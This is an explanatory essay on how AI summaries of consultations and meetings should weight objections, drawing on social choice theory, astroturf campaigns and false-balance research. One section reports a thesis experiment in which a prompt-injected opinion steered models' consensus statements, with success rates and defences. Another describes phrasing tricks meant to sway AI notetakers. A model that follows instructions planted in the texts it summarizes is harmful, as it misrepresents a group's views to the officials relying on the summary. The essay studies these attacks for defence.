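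When only the resident at 2 has objected, any of the other four can move the median closer to their own score by inventing an objection. With the mean, only three of them can, because the resident at 5 already has their ideal result. If all five object, they all get the same extra weight, so the results are the same as if no one had objected. People who are satisfied with the draft and honest enough not to complain lose out.

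In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin considered choices along a single line, where people like a result less the further it is from their favourite point. He showed that among rules that use only these favourite points and treat everyone alike, only versions of the median never reward a false report. These rules take the middle value of people's reports and some fixed positions that the designer adds in advance.

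A designer can use those fixed positions to favour critics without rewarding lying. Adding two permanent zeros to the honest scores gives 0, 0, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with a median of 5. No resident can get a result they prefer by lying. But the designer has to decide beforehand which end of the scale to favour, and the adjustment stays the same even if nobody has a serious objection. Giving objectors double weight fails because the weight depends on what people say. Giving double weight to people who live on the street would be safer, since people can't invent an address as easily as a complaint.

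Most summaries can't be arranged along a single line, however. One resident may care about ambulances and another about café tables, and they could rank a dozen possible summaries in any order. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, for choices like this, any rule that never rewards a false ranking must let one person decide everything. The result holds when at least three outcomes are possible, people may rank them in any order, and the rule involves no chance.

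A summarizer that follows a fixed rule and takes account of more than one person's views must therefore sometimes reward someone for misrepresenting theirs. Adding randomness does little to solve this. Printing one resident's comment at random would remove any reason to lie, but it would be a poor summary of the group's opinion.

The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or whether anyone could spot them. To spot one, a resident would have to guess what the others wrote and how the model would respond. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, and a simple majority vote for or against the closure gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly.

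### More reasons or more names

If a summarizer merges repeated points and gives each distinct point a sentence, a critic can get more space by splitting one complaint into several. In the town of 40, the resident who worries about ambulances gets one sentence out of nine. By writing separately about ambulances, fire engines and doctors' visits, the same person could get three sentences out of 11, or 27% of the text. This works only if the points look different enough, because a good summarizer might merge all three under "emergency access".

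Software already helps people find many grounds for objecting. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025) quotes a Guardian article on Objector, a British service for people upset about building plans near their homes. Objector scans a planning application, ranks possible objections as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters and speeches. Specialists interviewed for Out-Law News' *Planning system 'must keep pace' with increased AI use in objections* warned that the service lacks transparency.

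Objector's users may be sincere. Someone who lives beside a building site may have several genuine objections and not know how to express them. The service shows that people can now produce a long list of objections cheaply, but there is no sign that its makers designed it to influence summarizers.

Extra names have a different effect. Take the town's summary with one sentence per reason, and compare a crowd of fake opponents with one inventive one:

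| | Support in a tally | Opponents' share of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 40 honest residents | 75% | 67% |
| 30 fake opponents added, all repeating existing objections | 43% | 67% |
| One fake opponent added, with six new objections | 73% | 80% |

The crowd reverses the tally without changing the summary, because merging removes the copies, while the single inventive opponent adds six sentences to the summary but barely changes the tally. A town that uses only one of the two methods is therefore open to one kind of manipulation. Publishing both would at least reveal a large gap between them, although honest residents can also produce one.

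Merging protects against copies only when the summary has room for every reason. In a summary limited to the three most popular reasons, the town's opponents get no space. If the 30 fake opponents all mention ambulances, that objection becomes the most popular reason and takes one of the three places.

### Campaigns against rules on vapes and gas heaters

One documented campaign targeted a 2023 British consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's findings on the episode. The bots concentrated on opposing one proposal, to restrict the sale of disposable vapes.

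Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if bots had been counted, while 79.6% were in favour once the bots were removed. The department noticed that the data did not fit the path a person takes through the form, and that many duplicates arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. It excluded these responses from its decision, and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the department withheld the technical data, and they could not tell who had sent the responses.

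This campaign would not have affected an AI summary of written comments. According to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, the consultation had 71 questions, and all but two of the flagged responses answered only three of them, by ticking boxes and without adding any text. The campaign instead attacked a tally, the tool that would have put the town's nine sentences in perspective.

Written campaigns are closer to what a summarizer would read. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California voted on fees for gas heaters. More than 20,000 comments against the proposal came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing individual rather than identical letters. The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed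 California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the board rejected the proposal seven to five.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, since an agenda item usually attracts only a handful of comments. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, about 250 people had joined the meeting, and many speakers worried about cost. The newspaper could not establish how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. California lawmakers have since asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

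The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer traced a third campaign to the tobacco firm Philip Morris. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, they found that the company had used AI to write hundreds of responses from fake "citizens" against stricter EU rules on vapes. The campaign group Generation Without Tobacco says in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) that Dutch health organisations filed complaints and that a large majority of parliament condemned the campaign.

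All three campaigns opposed a new rule, but that doesn't show that their organisers expected objections to carry extra weight, because anyone who wants to stop a rule has to object to it. If the British government had asked whether disposable vapes should stay on sale, the same bots would presumably have ticked "yes".

Online sellers often have an incentive to post fake praise for their own products. A summarizer that favours complaints would make it more attractive to attack a rival's product instead. Seven complaints about smell were enough to get a mention in Amazon's summary for tennis balls with more than 4,300 ratings. Seven fake one-star reviews would lower a 4.7-star average from 4,300 ratings by less than 0.01 stars, so a rival might do much more damage through the summary than through the average.

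That calculation assumes the fake reviews get past the shop's filters, which they might. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) had a ChatGPT model write fake reviews using prompts that imitated real customers' habits, including more frequent errors in two-star and three-star reviews. It concludes that neither people nor machines could tell the fake reviews from genuine ones. The paper did not test whether the fakes would change a summary.

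### One planted text in a group of five

An experiment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, comes closest to measuring what a single dishonest participant can do. It used opinions from the Habermas Machine study on 62 policy questions. In each group, the researchers replaced one opinion with a text designed to make the model describe the group as for or against the proposal. Seven small models wrote consensus statements from the opinions with and without the planted text, and software classified each statement as for, against or ambiguous.

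The analysis kept only cases in which the model had matched the group's majority before the attack. That left 35,521 pairs of statements:

| Statement before the attack | Planted text | Statements that switched to the planted side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | In favour | 79.2% |
| Against | In favour | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Against | 49.2% |
| In favour | Against | 35.3% |

All seven models were easiest to manipulate when opinion was evenly split, which Gudiño-Rosero attributes to the lack of a clear majority. Manipulation also matters most in these groups, because members of a lopsided group can more easily recognise a false statement about it.

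Planted support worked considerably better than planted criticism, which would be less likely if models generally gave critics an advantage. But the planted texts were *prompt injections*, inputs written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of its original task. Texts phrased as orders worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. The experiment therefore mainly measured how readily a model follows a participant's instructions, and a model could follow supporters' instructions more readily while still giving honest objections extra weight. Nobody has run the same test with ordinary exaggerated opinions.

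An attack's political leaning mattered as well as the direction of the proposal. In nearly all the models, attacks were more successful when they pushed towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the UK. The parties took no part in the discussions, but the researchers compared each attack with the parties' manifestos to see who would have benefited.

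They then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often its statements still came out wrong:

| Defences in use | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and deletes planted texts | 47.7% |
| The same, and each remaining opinion becomes a stance with a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, and training teaches the model to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

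The detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, but it removed less than a fifth of the failures. Many of the remaining failures probably happened because the model counts poorly, which would explain why training it to make a tally helped most. Giving the untrained model a calculator for the tally lowered the failure rate to 29.6%.

Even without an attack, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of the statements. Under attack, it also turned 27% to 29% of the statements that should have opposed a proposal into ambiguous ones, so it did not always restore the verdict of groups of critics. Rewriting opinions as lists of reasons can also lose nuance. Once a detector is public, attackers can study it and write texts that it misses.

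A detector for planted instructions wouldn't stop a resident who overstates an objection in ordinary language. The tally gives some protection against exaggeration, because a furious "no" counts the same as a mild one, but it gives none against 30 fake residents, who each get a vote.

### Speaking for the notetaker

People in meetings can influence an AI summary by changing how they talk. Evron and Schneier call this *AI summarization optimization*, after search engine optimization, the practice of getting web pages to the top of search results. They expect people to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many tools' summaries. They also expect short statements, repetition, contrasts of the form "this, not that", and remarks timed for the start of a meeting or a change of topic.

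Their article is a forecast that uses invented dialogue rather than observed meetings. It draws on research showing that models can overweight the beginning and end of a text and respond to particular phrasings. That makes the forecast plausible, but a phrase that works on one notetaker may fail on another. In a survey by Fellow.ai, which sells an AI notetaker, 84% of professionals said they change how they speak when one is present, according to Shadow AI Watch. They may just be more careful about jokes and gossip, so the figure isn't evidence that people are trying to manipulate the summary.

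These tactics don't depend on a preference for objections. In one of Evron and Schneier's examples, a speaker tells colleagues that what matters is "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun". A manager who says this is using the notetaker to play down a criticism. Managers often open meetings and sum up at the end, so they may find it easier than dissenters to exploit a model that favours what is said at those moments.

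Some of the defences in the article could make this worse. Evron and Schneier suggest that notetakers could weight remarks by the speaker's role, require several sources to agree, and favour "consensus over fervor". Each would make it harder for one person to manipulate the record, but would also make the record less likely to include a fault that only a junior engineer noticed. They also suggest labelling every point with the name of the person who made it, which would expose a manipulator without removing the lone objection.

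Rowe replies in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* that people have always manipulated meeting minutes. Whoever takes the notes controls the account of the meeting, and attendees have long chosen when to speak and how to frame a decision. Rowe would rather organisations address the incentives behind this behaviour than try to ban particular phrases.

Campaigns could supply most of the responses to a consultation even before language models were in common use. When the British government asked for views on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to figures that Maani and Gilmore cite. A large number of letters can sway a human official too.

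Rowe accepts that automation makes the old practice of influencing whoever writes the summary more technical, less visible and easier to repeat. Many organisations use the same few models, so a phrase that works in one meeting could work in thousands, whereas a person who learns how to impress one secretary has to start again with the next. Someone who knows which model a council uses could also run a draft objection through it and revise the objection until it appears in the summary, a service no human official would offer.

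TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that AI has also made complaints so easy to submit that British public bodies are struggling with the volume. An organiser once had to persuade thousands of people to sign the same postcard, which officials could recognise as part of a campaign. A model can write thousands of letters with different wording and reasons, which could defeat both a filter that looks for duplicates and a summarizer that merges repeated points.

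Officials could respond by checking identities. But every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part, as Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian about the vaping consultation. A resident who would criticise a council plan anonymously might stay silent if the form asked for a name and address, and then their objection wouldn't reach the summarizer.

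## What would a fair weighting of objections be?

How much weight an objection should get depends on what the summary is for. A summary can report how many people hold each view, give their reasons, or state what the group as a whole should accept. Many summaries combine all three in one paragraph, although fairness means something different for each.

A count is fair if it is accurate. The 30 supporters and 10 opponents of the street closure should be reported as 30 and 10, however good either side's arguments are. A list of reasons is fair if it is complete and describes each reason in a way that the people who gave it would accept. The concern about ambulances belongs on the list whether one resident raised it or 20 did. It is harder to say what makes a recommendation fair, because someone has to decide how far the majority's wishes should give way to the needs of a few.

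*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses an example to show why no single standard fits every recommendation. Of 100 people, 60 rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority wants A, but B is nobody's last choice. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for A, since 60% of the public would constantly challenge B. If they are times for a meeting, B is better, because A would leave the hall half empty. If they are ways to settle an armed dispute, A is unlikely to stop the violence.

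To test the possible rules on the street example, suppose also that the two opponents who raised disabled access are disabled themselves, and that a full closure would stop them from reaching their homes by car.

### People or reasons

Weighting by head count treats everyone alike and shows a councillor what the town wants. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, argue for it with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. They call a summary with one equally long statement for each opinion "highly misleading". Their standard, like proportional representation, gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so the majority's opinion would get nine tenths of the summary.

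In a 200-word summary of the street consultation, this rule gives the supporters 150 words, the opponents 50, and the two disabled residents ten. Ten words are enough to name their problem but not to explain it. Enríquez and colleagues want AI summaries both to preserve minority perspectives and to match the real distribution of preferences, but those aims can conflict in a short text.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice*, turn the head-count principle into a guarantee for groups. Their method produces a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, each setting out a whole viewpoint. The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. For n people and k statements, it works like this:

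1. Assign every person to one statement on the slate, with about n/k people per statement.
2. Look for a group of at least n/k people who would all give some possible statement a certain rating or higher.
3. If every member of that group gives their assigned statement a lower rating than that, the assignment fails.

A slate passes if at least one assignment leaves out no group that is large enough to earn a statement and united enough to agree on one.

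With 40 residents and four statements, a group needs ten people to claim a statement, so the ten opponents just qualify. If all ten would give "keep the street open" a high rating, a slate of four statements in favour of closure fails. With only three statements, a group needs at least 14 people, so the opponents are too few to claim one. The two disabled residents would have a claim of their own only if the slate had at least 20 statements.

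The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because one satisfied group member is enough to meet it. Suppose the only opposing statement on the slate is about the bus stop, and it pleases only the resident who raised that issue. The other nine opponents are then one person too few to have a claim, so the slate meets the guarantee.

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked another 100 people to rate them. They then matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of these 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead read all the opinions and wrote five statements in one step, 78 people said the same of theirs, so the formal method brought only a modest improvement in this trial.

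The original nine-sentence summary weighted objections by distinct reason. This rule suits the town's traffic engineer better than its councillor, and people can exploit it by splitting one reason into several. It also gives an objection about moving a bus stop one line, the same as an objection about losing access to one's home.

### Answering an objection instead of counting it

A group can also weight an objection by its merit, meaning how well it stands up to evidence and argument. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet, has long tried to do this. Voting would be hard for the IETF because it has participants but no members, so it would be unclear who could vote. Open consultations have a similar problem, because their counts cover only the people who replied, who may differ from the public.

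*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains *rough consensus*, an alternative engineers use to counting heads. A working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If the group has honestly considered an objection and has good reason to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees. Having many people say the objection is invalid does not count as a reason. Resnick warns that counting heads can let "important minority views" get "lost in the noise".

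This is very different from voting. In one invented case, 100 engineers say that a new protocol is ready, but a few object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus, however large the majority.

In the other case, a handful of experts agree on a design after answering an objection from a colleague who prefers a more elegant algorithm. The colleague then recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair can still declare rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against, though he calls this the most controversial part of the document.

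Under this approach, the council would have to reply to each of the six objections to closing the street, rather than just point to the 30 supporters. The ambulance service could say whether a closure would delay it. The council could accommodate the two disabled residents' objection by giving them permits to drive in, or only address it by explaining why it won't issue them.

The main difficulty is that someone has to judge the answers. An IETF chair uses technical judgment, and participants can appeal the decision. Resnick tells chairs to separate choices that people merely find unappealing from choices that have a real defect. In a town, where to draw that line is a political question. A resident who prefers easy deliveries to café tables has not made a technical mistake, and no evidence will settle the disagreement. A summarizer that ranked objections by merit would be drawing the line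 for the council, in a text that readers take for a neutral report.

RFC 7282 is also a statement of principles rather than a binding procedure. Resnick wrote it partly because IETF groups had drifted towards majority voting. Even engineers with a shared technical goal find it hard to keep using the method.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC define consensus in a way that considers both objections and the importance of the people behind them. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, reproduces the definition from their 2004 guide: general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also seek to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but a note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. In their procedures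 for writing standards, ISO and IEC say that consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections".

The definition refers to interests rather than numbers of people. Disabled residents are arguably an important part of the interests concerned in a street closure, even if only two of them replied. As long as they sustain their objection and the council has not dealt with it, a summary should not report a consensus in the town, though it can report that three quarters of the residents are in favour. The definition's weakness is the word "important", because whoever applies it has to decide whose interests qualify.

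### Who has most to lose

Another possibility is to give objections more weight when the objector has more at stake. The best argument for this is that a head count gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious loss. For example, a supporter who would enjoy a café table counts as much as a neighbour who could no longer get home.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that each of the 30 supporters would gain one unit of benefit from the closure, and that eight of the opponents would lose one unit each. The closure is then ahead by 22 units before anyone considers the two disabled residents. With L as the loss to each of them,

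net benefit = 30 − 8 − 2L

The closure does more harm than good if L is greater than 11, meaning that losing car access to one's home is more than 11 times as bad as missing out on safer, cleaner or livelier surroundings is for a typical supporter. Many people would say it is that much worse.

But people have no agreed unit for comparing such losses, and they could exaggerate their own. A council can check who has a disabled parking permit, but not how much a person would miss the bus stop. A summarizer can check even less, because it has only what people wrote. It can report that two residents say they would lose access to their homes and leave readers to decide how much that matters.

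The calculation also considers only two options, closing the street or leaving it open. If permits would solve the two residents' problem with little burden on anyone else, nobody needs to know the exact value of L. High stakes are therefore a reason to look for another option before adding up gains and losses.

### The power to block

The strongest weight an objection can have is a veto. The best argument for a veto is that it protects people from outcomes they could not live with. Its main drawback is that one stubborn person can stop everything. A veto over change also favours the existing arrangement. If every resident could veto closing the street, it would stay open even if 39 of the 40 wanted to close it.

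Some organisations limit the veto for this reason. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges* describes a "unanimity minus two" rule, under which a proposal can pass with up to two members against it. The rule stops a lone objector from blocking a proposal, but it would not protect the two disabled residents, who have the most to lose. If the council won over the other eight opponents, it could close the street even though these two still objected.

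Moulin, the economist who showed that versions of the median never reward a false report, also devised the proportional veto, which grows with the size of the group. Ianovski and Kondratev give the exact formula. With n voters and m options, a group of size t can veto

v = ⌈m × t/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A group can block an option if all its members prefer every option that the group would leave standing. The options that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*.

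In the example with 60 and 40 people, each camp can veto one of the three options, because 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 both round up to 2, and a camp can veto one fewer than that number. The 40 veto A and the 60 veto C, which leaves the compromise, B.

The street's residents have much less equal power, and it depends on how many options there are:

| Group | Vetoes with 3 options | Vetoes with 5 options | Vetoes with 21 options |
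|---|---|---|---|
| 30 supporters | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 opponents | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 disabled residents | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the council offers five options, from strictest to loosest: a full closure, a closure with permits for disabled residents, a closure with permits and morning deliveries, a closure at weekends only, and no closure. The supporters prefer stricter options and the opponents looser ones. The opponents use their one veto on the full closure. The supporters block the three loosest options, which leaves the closure with permits for disabled residents.

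This is an attractive result, but the two residents could not have secured it alone, because all ten opponents had to rank the full closure last. The result also depended on the list of options. If the council had offered only a full closure, a closure with permits and no closure, the opponents would have had no veto, and the full closure would have won. The proportional veto also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

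Giving small groups too much power could leave the town with no decision. If every resident had an absolute veto, one supporter of closing the street could rule out leaving it open, and one opponent could rule out every kind of closure. Moulin proved that a proportional veto always leaves at least one option.

Chooi and colleagues adapt the proportional veto to AI-written statements. A model writes a set of drafts. Software then picks a participant at random, removes the draft that person likes least, and repeats this with further random participants until one draft is left. The number of drafts needed depends on how strong a guarantee the organiser wants, not on the size of the population.

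In their simulations, the researchers used a related veto rule to choose among 20 statements about abortion, based on the rankings of 20 simulated voters. They measured how far each winner fell short of the guarantee for a full set of 100 voters and 100 statements, with 0 as a perfect score. The veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method (used in the Habermas Machine) 0.0108, and choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings 0.0865. Picking a statement at random averaged 0.0609, so choosing by first-place rankings was worse than chance at avoiding statements a sizeable group would want to block.

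The set of drafts plays the same role as the council's list of options. If a model writes mostly mild variations on the majority's view, a minority will use up its vetoes on near-identical statements. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to voters. One of their solutions is to have the model write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters, so that each camp's share of the drafts roughly matches its share of the people.

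### When objections get too much weight

*False balance* means giving two sides similar prominence when nearly all the experts or evidence support one of them. Koehler (2016) tested whether it misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side, in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*

In three similar experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such. These participants distinguished less sharply between the five acclaimed films and the five mediocre ones. The effect was fairly small in two of the experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59),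 where people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. In that experiment, people who saw only the counts gave the acclaimed films an average estimate of 88.9, while those who also read the opposing excerpts gave them 84.0.

Koehler then showed 402 people the views of a panel of economists on one of four questions. For one question, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. On questions like this one, participants who also read a comment from each side thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the panel, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage.

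These results cast doubt on whether a tally would solve the problem, because every participant had the exact figures. Showing the economists' figures before rather than after the comments also made no clear difference to perceived agreement. Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not allow for how a comment was selected, even when they know. Seeing two camps may pull their estimates towards an even split, or the conflict may make them feel less certain in general. The experiments did not test which explanation is right.

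Northwestern University (2022) reports three more experiments in which false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus on issues such as climate change. David Rapp, a psychologist and one of the researchers, compares false balance to treating doctors as evenly split when 99 recommend life-saving surgery and one disagrees.

Unlike agreement among economists, which is evidence about what a carbon tax would do, agreement among residents mainly shows what they want. But a councillor who reads a summary still has to estimate how many people are on each side, as Koehler's participants did. If the summary quotes one supporter and one opponent, the councillor may well underestimate the support for the closure, even with "30 to 10" printed above the quotations.

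### When objections get too little

Koehler's work also contains evidence of the opposite error. In the experiment where people rated the excerpts, another group read two typical reviews of each film instead of the two extremes. All participants then rated how much the critics had generally agreed. The average was 2.5 for people who had read the extreme reviews, 3.6 for those who had seen only the counts, and 4.5 for those who had read typical reviews. Two typical reviews therefore made the critics seem more united than the counts alone did. A summary that illustrates only the common view could likewise leave readers thinking that hardly anyone objects.

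Losing a warning is a more serious harm. If a summarizer reduced Resnick's first case to "participants broadly support the protocol, with some technical concerns", the standard could go ahead with a flaw that congests networks. The case is invented, so it shows how the harm could happen, not how often it does. But the reasoning applies wherever one person may know something that others don't, which is also why dissent can improve a group's decisions.

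Readers can correct for an overemphasized objection more easily than for a missing one. A councillor who reads too much about ambulances can ask how many people mentioned them, or phone the ambulance service, but has no reason to ask when the summary leaves ambulances out. This is a good argument for being generous when deciding which objections to include, and strict when describing how many people share them.

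Too much caution also causes problems. If summaries always feature every possible objection prominently, readers may stop noticing the serious ones, and a council may put off changes that most residents want and that would do little harm to anyone.

### What a developer's rulebook covers

People who paste comments into a chatbot rarely specify how to weight objections, so the developer's general rules for the model may matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback and post a summary on a public blog. In the recommended response, the assistant plans to remove identifying details and show the user a draft before publishing. The example concerns privacy, which is relevant to small minorities because neighbours could easily work out who "two disabled residents"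 are.

OpenAI's guidance on viewpoints is more general. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea from an earlier version as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". This makes sense for a question like whether rent control works, where the model can draw on published research. It is harder to apply to 40 residents, who are not sources in that sense. "Significant" could refer to how many people hold a view (head count), how good the evidence for it is (merit), or how much depends on it (stakes). The two disabled residents' view would get little weight by head count and a lot by stakes.

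In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the instruction to assume an objective point of view among the user-level rules, which are defaults that a user can change. An official who asks only for "the main concerns" or only for "the overall view" has already chosen how to weight objections. The most reliable way to get a particular balance is therefore to ask for it explicitly.

### Rewriting the street summary

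The original nine-sentence summary might have read like this:

> Closing the street would make children safer. The air would be cleaner. There would be room for café tables. However, deliveries would be harder. Disabled residents could lose access. Traffic could move to neighbouring streets. Shops could lose trade. Ambulances could lose time. The bus stop would have to move.

This version hides the majority, and a reader can't tell which objection matters most to the person who made it. A better version would keep the count, the reasons and the state of the discussion apart. Suppose the council has already replied to two of the objections:

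> The town asked 40 residents about closing the street to cars. Thirty are in favour, ten each for children's safety, cleaner air and room for café tables. Ten are against. Two each raised deliveries, access for disabled residents, traffic on neighbouring streets and lost trade, and one each raised ambulances and moving the bus stop. Both people who raised disabled access say they could no longer reach their homes by car. The council has answered that vans could deliver before 10 a.m. and that the bus stop would move 50 metres. It has not answered the other four objections.

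The objections and the council's replies take up 75 of the 109 words, or 69%. By that measure, the opponents' representation ratio is about 2.8, slightly higher than before. Yet the new version is much fairer to the supporters, because it states their majority at the start and shows that no objection came from more than two people. It is also fairer to the two disabled residents, whose problem now has its own sentence.

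The number beside each reason should be the number of people who gave it, so that a resident who complains about deliveries five times counts once. Someone who gives several reasons should count under each of them, with a note that the figures add up to more than the number of people. If anyone could reply, the opening sentence should make that clear, because a view shared by 30 of 40 volunteers may not reflect opinion in the town.

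Software should produce the counts before the model starts writing, since models often lose or distort numbers. The model can merge "lorries can't unload" with "no room for delivery vans", but it should keep a record of which comments it merged. An official can then check whether it merged two different objections.

Marking an objection as unanswered takes more care. A model can check whether the council has published a reply, but someone whom residents can hold responsible should decide whether the reply is good enough, as an IETF chair has to do. The summary should therefore use "answered" to mean only that a reply exists, and include the reply so that readers can judge it.

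Koehler's results suggest that some readers will still overestimate the opposition, because the new version describes one objection in detail and no reason in favour. He proposes testing whether people judge better when they see comments in proportion to how common each view is. For the street, that could mean three short quotations from supporters for every one from an opponent. A picture might also help, such as a row of 40 figures with 30 in one colour. In a study Koehler cites, information about the weight of scientific opinion on vaccines did more to offset false balance when a photograph of scientists accompanied it.

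Finally, the residents should see the draft before the council does. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a "trust, but verify" approach. Participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the AI's slate, and the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a group that the slate wrongly leaves out. A small town could simply ask each resident whether the list includes their reason and describes it accurately.

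The wording of that question affects which objections people raise. Resnick says that asking whether everyone is happy with a choice invites every kind of objection, while asking whether anyone can't live with it tends to bring out only the serious ones. Asking residents what they dislike about the draft would turn the check into a critique round. That could give the opponents extra influence over the result, as the critique round in the Habermas Machine did for minorities. Asking only whether the draft records their view correctly lets the resident who wrote about ambulances restore a missing objection without changing the count of 30 to ten.
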